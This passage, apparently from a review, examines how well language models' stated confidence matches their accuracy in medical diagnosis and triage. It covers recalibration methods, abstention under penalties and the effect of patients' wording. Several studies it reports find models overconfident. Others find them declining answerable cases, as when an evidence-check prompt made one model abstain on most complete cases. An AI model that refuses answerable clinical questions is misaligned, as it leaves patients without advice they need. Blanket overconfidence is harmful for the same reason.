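Nazzal's experiment on memory problems shows where a model's confidence can fail, although it varied the evidence rather than severity. The vignettes covered five levels of evidence, from strong for Alzheimer-type decline to strong for depression, and at each level the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model, gpt-4.1-nano, completed nine trials for each combination. In the table, "moderate" describes the evidence, not how ill the patient was.

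| Evidence | Information | Accuracy (nine trials) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, for Alzheimer-type decline | Clear | 100% | 85.0% |
| | Conflicting | 44.4% | 72.8% |
| | Incomplete | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Moderate, for depression | Clear | 100% | 80.6% |
| | Conflicting | 100% | 75.6% |
| | Incomplete | 100% | 71.1% |

With strong evidence, the model was right every time. It was underconfident in every group but one, where it was overconfident by 28 points.

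That gap could be partly due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 73% would answer four or fewer of nine independent trials correctly about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of 12 groups.

All seven errors were in the same direction, with the model attributing Alzheimer-type decline to depression. This doesn't establish that the model does worse on more severe diseases. Alzheimer's disease is progressive and incurable, but depression can also be fatal, and the two conditions differ in many other ways. Nazzal suggests that the model gave too much weight to signs of depression or treated depression as the safer default, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

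After adjustment for the strength of the evidence and the prompt format, incomplete information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect. This could matter for dangerous diseases that resemble harmless ones, because some of the patient's symptoms may suggest the dangerous disease and others the harmless one.

Newer models may not share this weakness. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, but its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by about 21 points. Finding out where it becomes overconfident would require harder cases.

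### When the right answer is missing

*When Confidence Fails* includes a test of what models do when none of the diagnoses or treatments on offer is right. The researchers took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the correct choice.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Accuracy, option removed | Confidence, option removed |
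|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of the five models on the original questions but became overconfident by 50 points when the right answer was missing, so good calibration on one version of the questions doesn't guarantee it on another. GPT-5's confidence still fell by 12 points, so it gave fewer high-confidence wrong answers than the other models, even though it chose the new option only half as often as GPT-4o.

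The test probably exaggerates the problem. Removing an option doesn't remove any information about the patient, so "insufficient information" is not strictly true. A model that knows the right answer but doesn't see it among the options might reasonably pick the closest alternative. A patient who asks an open question doesn't limit the model to a list of options.

The researchers also added warnings that some clinical details might be missing to the original questions. Average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points, which they consider a failure to recognise uncertainty. But accuracy also changed by less than 3 points. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a larger drop in confidence would have worsened its calibration.

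### Differences between specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared 11 specialties using 1,810 exam questions. They asked each model every question ten times and measured how much its choices varied. GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy in cardiology (about 89%) and gastroenterology (about 90%), but its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each AUROC is based on about 15 wrong answers, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

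GPT-4.1's calibration scores are harder to interpret. In speech and language pathology, it was right 31% of the time and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with those results would normally have a Brier score above 0.2, but the paper gives 0.016 as the average of its ECE and Brier score.

The more accurate open models were not always better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89% of paediatric questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. A biomedical version of Llama was the most accurate of the ten open models on questions about procedures, yet on those questions it had the worst calibration and discrimination (how well confidence separates right from wrong answers) among the models compared. Procedures were the hardest type of question for most models, and discrimination was generally worse on harder types.

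Specialty is a poor substitute for severity, since cardiology includes both heart attacks and harmless murmurs. Difficulty also differs from severity. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. It also introduced LifeEval, a test for comparing levels of difficulty that does not vary the severity of disease.

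### Why severity might affect calibration

If confidence proves less reliable for severe diseases, several factors could explain it, but no study here has tested any of them by varying severity.

| Possible cause | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few severe cases in training | The model is less accurate about them without becoming less confident | Suggested but untested |
| Extra weight on rare cases in training | The model overstates the probability of rare, severe diseases | Tested in simpler models |
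| Atypical symptoms | The model trusts misleading signs | Partly tested, through conflicting evidence |
| Naming the disease that a doctor must rule out | Stated confidence reflects priority as well as probability | Untested |

*Aletheia*'s developers attribute its higher accuracy on conditions of high and moderate severity to the larger number of such cases in training. They also blame its poor calibration for critical conditions on synthetic training data, whose probabilities clinicians had not verified. But synthetic cases made up most of the whole training set, so they don't explain why calibration would be worse for critical conditions. The diseases with the highest training weights also included cerebral malaria, eclampsia and neonatal sepsis, all of which can kill quickly. A proper test would train several copies of one model on different numbers of severe cases and compare their calibration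 on the same new patients.

Correcting for a shortage of severe cases can itself cause miscalibration. URGENTIAPARSE was trained with each patient weighted in inverse proportion to the size of their triage class, so a class 1 patient counted about 88 times as much as a class 3 patient. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian tumour models strongly overestimated the risk of cancer after a similar correction. The weighting could therefore explain the overconfident class 1 predictions, though the Lille researchers did not test this.

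Atypical symptoms are a problem if they are more common in severe diseases, or if models notice them less. Nazzal's results show that a model can stay confident when the evidence conflicts. To find out whether severity adds to this, an evaluator would need typical and atypical cases of both mild and severe diseases.

The last possible cause is that models confuse the most likely disease with the most important one to rule out. One exam question in Testoni and Calixto's study describes a woman with severe abdominal pain and a calcified mass near her gallbladder, and asks which diagnosis doctors should exclude first, which may not be the most likely one. A model that learns from such questions might name a heart attack with 70% confidence because the patient needs an urgent test, not because a heart attack is 70% likely. An evaluator would then count it as overconfident whenever the test was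 negative. Evaluators could check for this by asking separately for the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous plausible one, with a probability for each.

### Recalibrating each stratum

An evaluator can correct a model's confidence without retraining it. *ConfTriage* (2026) does this for a language model that estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant, and passes some cases to a specialist image classifier instead. One of its methods, Platt scaling, converts the stated confidence $c$ into a corrected probability $\hat{p}$:

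$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = A\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + B$$

The evaluator chooses $A$ and $B$ to fit cases with known outcomes. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, confidence stays the same. An $A$ below 1 makes the model's confidence less extreme, and a negative $B$ lowers it.

Suppose a model is well calibrated for mild cases, but in severe cases it is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 40% of the time when it states 60%. Fitting the severe cases separately gives an $A$ of about 0.45 and a $B$ of about −0.59, so a stated 75% becomes 48%. A single correction for all cases would mostly reflect the mild ones if they were more common. In the earlier example of 900 mild and 100 severe cases, a single correction would change nothing, because the two errors cancelled out.

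The correction is reliable only if it is based on enough severe cases. If the model stated 90% confidence in 10 severe cases and was right in 6, its true accuracy in such cases could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and correcting its confidence to 60% might make calibration worse. With 60 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. If one patient in 100 has a severe disease, collecting 100 severe cases takes about 10,000 patients, and collecting 100 at the same confidence level takes more if the model's confidence varies.

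*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) provides a larger source of test cases, with 4,041 emergency visits, each with a recorded urgency level. Recorded levels are sometimes wrong, however. The paper cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the study's definition of mistriage, so an evaluator would need to check the labels before using them to correct a model.

As in testing, the evaluator must define the severity groups using information available before the diagnosis, such as warning signs in a patient's message or the most dangerous disease that fits the symptoms. If the evaluator instead chose the correction based on the disease the model names, a melanoma that the model called harmless would get the correction for mild cases.

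### Learning from similar patients

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, build calibration into training. Their method applies to models that predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital, from a doctor's notes. It has four steps:

1. Train a medical language model to predict the outcome, and use it to turn each patient's notes into a list of numbers. Patients with similar notes get similar numbers.
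2. Train 32 small classifiers on these numbers and average their predictions.
3. Penalise the classifiers for being certain when they are wrong.
4. Find the 200 most similar patients in the training data, and pull the prediction slightly towards the share of them who had the outcome. For outcomes with less data, use 100 patients.

For the third step, let $\bar{p}$ be the predicted risk and $a$ the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The uncertainty $u$ runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when the predicted risk is 50%:

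$$u = \frac{-\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})}{\ln 2}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -(1-a)\ln u - a\ln(1-u)$$

If the model predicts a 2% risk of death, the penalty before weighting is 0.19 if the patient survives and 1.92 if the patient dies.

With the language model BioGPT, the full CURA method reduced the Brier score for seven-day mortality from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89. The third step alone reduced the Brier score to 0.019. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so assigning every patient a 0.88% risk would have given a better Brier score, about 0.009. By the same calculation, CURA's Brier scores were worse than those of a constant prediction for all five outcomes in the study. CURA ranked patients by risk much better than a constant prediction would, but its probabilities were probably still too high, perhaps because the training gave extra weight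 to the rare outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also report a "false reassurance rate", the share of patients who had the outcome although the model had confidently called them low-risk. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes. A prediction counted as confidently low-risk if the predicted risk was below 10% and the uncertainty was below 0.1. The second condition is much stricter, because uncertainty falls below 0.1 only when the predicted risk is under about 1.3%. A model that never predicted a risk that low could therefore have a false reassurance rate of zero, even for death within seven days, where the average risk was below 1%. For this reason, the rate needs to be reported with a calibration score.

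CURA's data included far more severe outcomes than the Lille study's, with about 2,800 deaths within seven days among 323,000 hospital stays. Even so, a typical group of 200 patients would include only one or two deaths, and each additional death would raise the group's estimated risk by half a percentage point.

Rare diseases are even harder. If the training data included only 30 patients with a dangerous disease, at least 171 of the 200 patients most similar to any one of them would not have that disease. If most of those had a harmless condition that looked the same in the notes, the fourth step would lower the predicted risk for the patients in most danger.

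## Whether models grow more cautious when errors cost more

Even a well-calibrated chatbot must still use its confidence to decide whether to answer, ask a question, refer the patient or decline. Researchers have tested this mainly by telling models how many points they will lose for a wrong answer. Models use their confidence to choose which questions to answer, but in most tests they barely raise the confidence they require before answering as the penalty grows.

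### Stated penalties

RiskEval, the test introduced in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gives one point for a right answer, deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and gives zero for the reply "ABSTAIN". Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the model has a probability $c$ of being right. If it answers, its average score is

$$c - 10(1-c) = 11c - 10$$

This is above zero only if $c$ is more than 10/11, or about 91%. For a penalty of $\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

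Ten models answered questions from three sets: school mathematics, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They kept answering almost every question as the penalty for errors rose. The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by $1+\lambda$, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

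| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit its own confidence | Score | Score if the threshold were applied to its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-nano needed at least 91% confidence to justify answering, but it answered with an average stated confidence of 51%. A program that withheld answers whenever GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was below that threshold would have avoided nearly all of the model's losses.

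In the last column, all ten models scored slightly or well below zero on these questions even with the threshold applied, so they would have done better by declining every question. The problem was their confidence, which was far too high, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Most models were much better calibrated on the science questions, where applying the threshold brought most scores close to zero.

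Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference, but both versions of the prompt also asked the model for its "best answer", which may have discouraged it from abstaining.

Models showed the same pattern on medical questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions from mathematics, science and the US medical licensing exam, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

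In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 with a scoring rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on science questions, but 93% to 99% of the time when the same choice was a pure gamble with no question to answer. They could weigh gains against losses, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

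In three separate steps, Wu and colleagues had each model answer a question, estimate its confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. On medical exam questions with a penalty of 8 for each wrong answer, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Putting all three steps in one prompt brought no consistent gain. When the penalty was low, the separate steps lowered the average score slightly because the models skipped questions they should have attempted.

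### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Despite these results, a model's confidence can be related to its decisions, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

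To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with its activity on questions where it only slightly did. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model read new questions. Shifting the activity towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and shifting it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. This is strong evidence of a causal link. However, because the researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model favoured answering over abstaining, the difference may reflect a general inclination to abstain as well as confidence.

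A final experiment told the models how much confidence to require before answering, from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but not by the right amounts. At a threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident, though it should have answered every time. With the original wording, Gemma hardly responded to the threshold until it reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained only 4% of the time when given the option. The study therefore shows that some models can act on their confidence, but not that models do so reliably when a prompt asks them to.

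### Declining more often without following the threshold

According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model can follow a stated threshold only if it is allowed to abstain, has a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that only gives the model the option to abstain can make it look cautious.

The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

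Abstention was already at 93% with the added line, so it had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the added line, one model also made decisions on up to 40% of questions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as declining to answer at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

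Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right. A model given a probability of 70%, for example, should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The models barely used the threshold even when given the probability, so better calibration alone would not have fixed these decisions.

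The studies fit together once the effect of confidence is separated from the effect of the stakes.

| Test | What the prompt said about the stakes | How it offered abstention | Effect of raising the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskEval | Points lost for a wrong answer | Within the scoring rule | Almost none |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Minimum confidence required | As a numbered option | More abstention, but not at the stated threshold |
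| Moon, rule only | Minimum confidence and the score for abstaining | Within the scoring rule | Slightly less abstention |
| Moon, with added line | The same | As one of two permitted replies | Almost none |

Confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the penalty has little effect on how many it declines. Prompt wording often matters more than confidence or the penalty, and model size may explain some of the remaining differences. Moon reports that in an earlier case study, four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

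Training can make models more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems, deducting points for wrong answers. Raising the deduction from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but raised abstentions from near zero to 34%. Training on medical questions produced the same trade-off, which carried over to an exam the models had not trained on. But each model learned one fixed level of caution. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, it responded only weakly. A chatbot would need this ability to be more cautious about a possible melanoma than about a wart.

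### When nobody states the stakes

Patients don't tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. When someone describes a growing, darkening mole, the chatbot has to infer this from what it knows about melanoma. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposed stating in the prompt how confident a model should be before it answers, points out that without a stated threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct. A model that answers readily will do better than a hesitant one when errors do little harm, and worse when they do serious harm.

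Models might respond better to severity than to a stated penalty. Medical texts repeatedly pair crushing chest pain with calling an ambulance, whereas few texts show anyone declining a trivia question to avoid losing 25 points. The triage tests described earlier are consistent with this, since advice generally became more urgent as acuity rose. A model that doesn't respond to $\lambda$ may therefore still send a patient with a suspected heart attack to hospital. The penalty tests can't confirm this because they never vary how dangerous the disease is.

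They also assign no penalty to abstention. Yet a reply of "I don't know" can delay a melanoma patient's care as much as false reassurance would. Under the UtilityBench scoring rule described earlier, a model facing a 10-point penalty for a wrong answer needs 91% confidence to answer if refusing carries no penalty, but only 18% if an unhelpful refusal loses 8 points. Referring the patient does much less harm than a wrong answer or an unhelpful refusal, so a cautious medical chatbot should usually recommend an examination instead of refusing to answer. A test that counts only refusals would not distinguish between these two responses.

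### Telling models to check the evidence

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt meant to make medical answers more cautious without any scoring rule. The prompt told models to list the evidence they had and the evidence that was missing, judge whether they had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if they didn't. Four models each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one. Many of the questions lacked clinical details that a doctor would need.

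The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, meaning a definite diagnosis or plan that the evidence did not support, with no clear statement of uncertainty or no request for the missing information. GPT-5.4-nano, acting as judge, found it in 49.3% of ordinary answers and 24.7% of those written with the evidence check. In a separate analysis of 330 pairs of answers to cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the evidence check lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% and raised the share of abstentions from 12.7% to 46.4%.

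| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, ordinary prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, evidence check | Change in correct diagnoses, answerable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

GPT-5.5 became more careful when information was missing and still diagnosed nearly as many of the complete cases. Gemini abstained on 82% of the complete cases, up from 18%, so most of its added caution on those cases was not a response to missing information. The overall fall of 30 points also does not represent a typical model well. The four models' changes average 19 points, and the overall figure can reach 30 only if Gemini accounted for at least 40% of the cases.

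The size of the safety gain depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two physicians who did not know either judge's verdict reviewed answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe. They agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could judge. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also almost half of the safe ones. The physicians' verdicts support the smaller estimate, although the samples contained too few unsafe answers to measure how many Sonnet misses. No clinician checked the scoring of correct diagnoses.

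The change in behaviour seems real. Afrasyab kept the prompt's four headings but told models to commit to an answer instead of advising them to hold back. The rate of unsafe overconfidence, as scored by the same judge, rose to 79.8%, so the judge was not just giving better scores to answers with those headings. Models also asked for missing information in 63.8% of answers with the evidence check, up from 10.6%. The experiment did not sort cases by severity, so it cannot show whether models held back more when the disease was dangerous.

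*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a similar trade-off in psychiatry. It used cases that experts had judged either sufficient or insufficient for a diagnosis, and told models that they could abstain. Models that diagnosed fewer of the insufficient cases generally declined more of the sufficient ones. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed more than 90% of the insufficient cases. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of those but declined nearly 60% of the sufficient ones.

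Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found that in medicine too, the wording of an abstention option affects how often a model chooses it. They replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. On difficult published cases with three wrong answers left, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise, it picked a wrong answer.

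Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as the gap between how often a model finds the right answer when it is present and how often the model abstains when the right answer is absent. The gap generally widened with model size within the families they tested, because accuracy improved faster than abstention. Of the three options, models chose asking for help, the closest to a referral, least often on average. The study varied the questions' ambiguity and wording, but not how dangerous the disease was.

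### Caution that follows severity

More caution is an improvement only if it is applied to the right cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which physicians and models graded answers to clinical questions, describes the aim as deferring likely errors selectively, not deferring more often. The physicians abstained more on harder questions, but only some of the models did. Severity should also affect deferral, so that of two equally uncertain cases, the one with the more dangerous possible disease is referred first.

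In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each has a 10% chance of having something worse than a harmless growth. As in the earlier example of referral thresholds, a needless referral counts as a loss of 1 unit. Missing the disease counts as a loss of 4 units for 900 of the patients and 99 units for the other 100.

| Policy | Patients referred | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 1,350 |
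| Refer 100 patients at random | 100 | 1,305 |
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 900 |
| Refer the 100 with the more dangerous possible disease | 100 | 450 |

Two of the policies refer the same number of patients, but one costs nearly three times as much as the other, so an evaluator who reported only the overall referral rate could not tell them apart. Referring everyone is better than referring nobody, but it costs twice as much as referring according to severity. A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will, at best, move it towards referring everyone (the third row).

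An evaluator could compare the effects of disease severity and a stated penalty for errors by taking paired mild and severe vignettes and adding the penalty to half of each kind. If the advice changed with the disease but not with the penalty, it would probably be based on familiar links between diseases and advice rather than on the consequences of a mistake. Those links would often be good enough, but they would be less reliable when an ordinary illness is dangerous for a particular patient, such as chickenpox in someone taking immune-suppressing drugs after a transplant.

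## What a stable result says about use with patients

Suppose a model passes a severity test. It is right in 98% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy in each group. A hospital still can't tell from this how many of its own patients the model will fail, because that depends on which diseases the patients have, how they describe their symptoms and what they do with the answer.

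### A different mix of patients

The model is wrong in 2% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, so its overall error rate depends on the share of cases that are severe. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 patients at each of two clinics.

| Share of severe cases | Errors in mild cases | Errors in severe cases | Overall error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 10 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
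| 40% | 12 | 80 | 9.2% | 90.8% |

The same model makes three times as many errors at the second clinic, and eight times as many in severe cases. Its average confidence still matches its accuracy, because both fall by the same amount. This is a benefit of being calibrated within each stratum, which the model in the earlier example of 1,000 patients was not.

These figures hold only if a clinic's severe cases are as easy to recognise as the ones in the test. They may not be, a problem that researchers who study diagnostic tests have long known as the spectrum effect. Many diseases run from barely present to obvious, and a diagnostic test makes most of its mistakes near the dividing line. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy people leaves out most of the borderline cases, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in practice.

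*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 97% of the others. In a second study, of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

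The drop can be large for computer models too. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.941 in a case-control study. The researchers expect this to fall to between 0.69 and 0.79 among emergency patients, where doctors must distinguish sepsis from viral infections and other inflammatory conditions. They based this estimate on earlier reviews and did not measure the drop.

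In this literature, "severity" usually means how advanced a disease is, not how much harm it can do. An early melanoma is dangerous but may show few of the textbook signs, so a model could pass a severity test made up of obvious melanomas and still be overconfident about early ones. Similarly, Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, saw models express the same numerical confidence about patients unlike any in their training as about textbook cases (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The article gives no figures for how often this happened.

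### Failures too rare for the test to find

Suppose the model also made no dangerous mistakes in 300 severe cases. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 cases, the limit is 1%. A service that advised 10,000 severely ill people a year could fail as many as 100 of them, even though the test found no failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 severe cases. If 5% of patients have a severe disease, finding that many would require following about 60,000 patients.

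Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. So for severe disease, $n$ must count only severe cases. If the 300 answers came from asking about 60 vignettes five times each, and the model always gave the same answer to a given vignette, the limit would be 3/60, or 5%.

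The rule also assumes that evaluators would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A scale that gives almost every reply a high score provides little reassurance. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* found no high-risk replies among 110 answers from five chatbots to questions about blood vessels and surgery. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or about 13% for any one chatbot, with an average of 22 replies each. The researchers say their results do not establish safety, partly because 107 of the 110 replies received the highest score for agreement with guidelines.

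### How patients describe their symptoms

Test vignettes usually present the relevant facts in clear order, whereas patients have to decide what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between patients' accounts and a finished case description the "preformulation gap". The way a patient words the same facts can also change a model's advice.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models and ten physicians. They used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful and making it more hesitant. They changed the tone only in cases that included a patient's own message. For each version, the models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they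 needed a test or referral. The majority verdict of three physicians on the original case counted as the right answer.

The last column of the table covers only cases where rewriting did not change the physicians' majority verdict. It averages over the three decisions and four kinds of rewriting.

| | Accuracy, original wording, all cases | Change after rewriting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
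| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |

GPT-4o and Qwen were about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases, so an ordinary test would not have shown how differently they respond to rewording. When patients sounded hesitant, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether they should see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, a larger effect than its average shows.

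In one message, a cancer patient described a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The hesitant version changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. For both versions, the physicians wanted the patient to have an appointment and a test or referral. Four of the five models recommended these for the original message but neither for the hesitant one. In another case, a hesitant account of stomach pain after a spicy lunch led all five models to add a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary. Hesitant wording can therefore make advice either too weak or too cautious.

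The physicians look steady in the table partly because the researchers excluded comparisons in which the physicians' majority verdict had changed. These made up between 9% and 27% of the comparisons, depending on the decision and the rewrite. Some of those changes may reflect differences between physicians, since no physician read two versions of the same case. The models' errors are harder to dismiss, because the physicians recommended the same care for both versions in the comparisons that remained. But the models are now old, and two messages with the same yes-or-no verdict may not be medically equivalent, since "some difficulty" sounds a little milder than "difficulty".

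Gourabathina and colleagues did not sort cases by severity, so we don't know whether wording matters more when a disease is dangerous. It could if people with serious symptoms tend to play them down. Friends and relatives can also play symptoms down, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change when they did (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. A severity test should therefore include a plain and a hesitant version of each mild and severe case. Otherwise, a stable result applies only to patients who describe their symptoms in the way the test does.

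### What people do with correct advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Both groups then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

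| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| The model read the whole scenario | 91% to 99% |
| The model talked with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant gave a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the first drop happened because participants left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article by one of the researchers, explains that participants didn't always notice or remember it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were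 only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. It was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that physicians had marked as red flags. The models alone gave the correct level of care 56.3% of the time, but participants who used them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care.

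The AI's confidence affected at least one participant's decision, which they explained by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That trust would be justified more often with a calibrated model, but the patient would still have to notice which claim the confidence applies to. The order of a reply also matters. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), the only useful next step in a reply to a dizzy user, a question about other symptoms, comes at the very end.

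Two conversations about bleeding around the brain show how these problems can combine. According to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), both participants described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one with a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room. "Worst headache ever" is a well-known warning sign of such bleeding, but few patients would know that their wording mattered.

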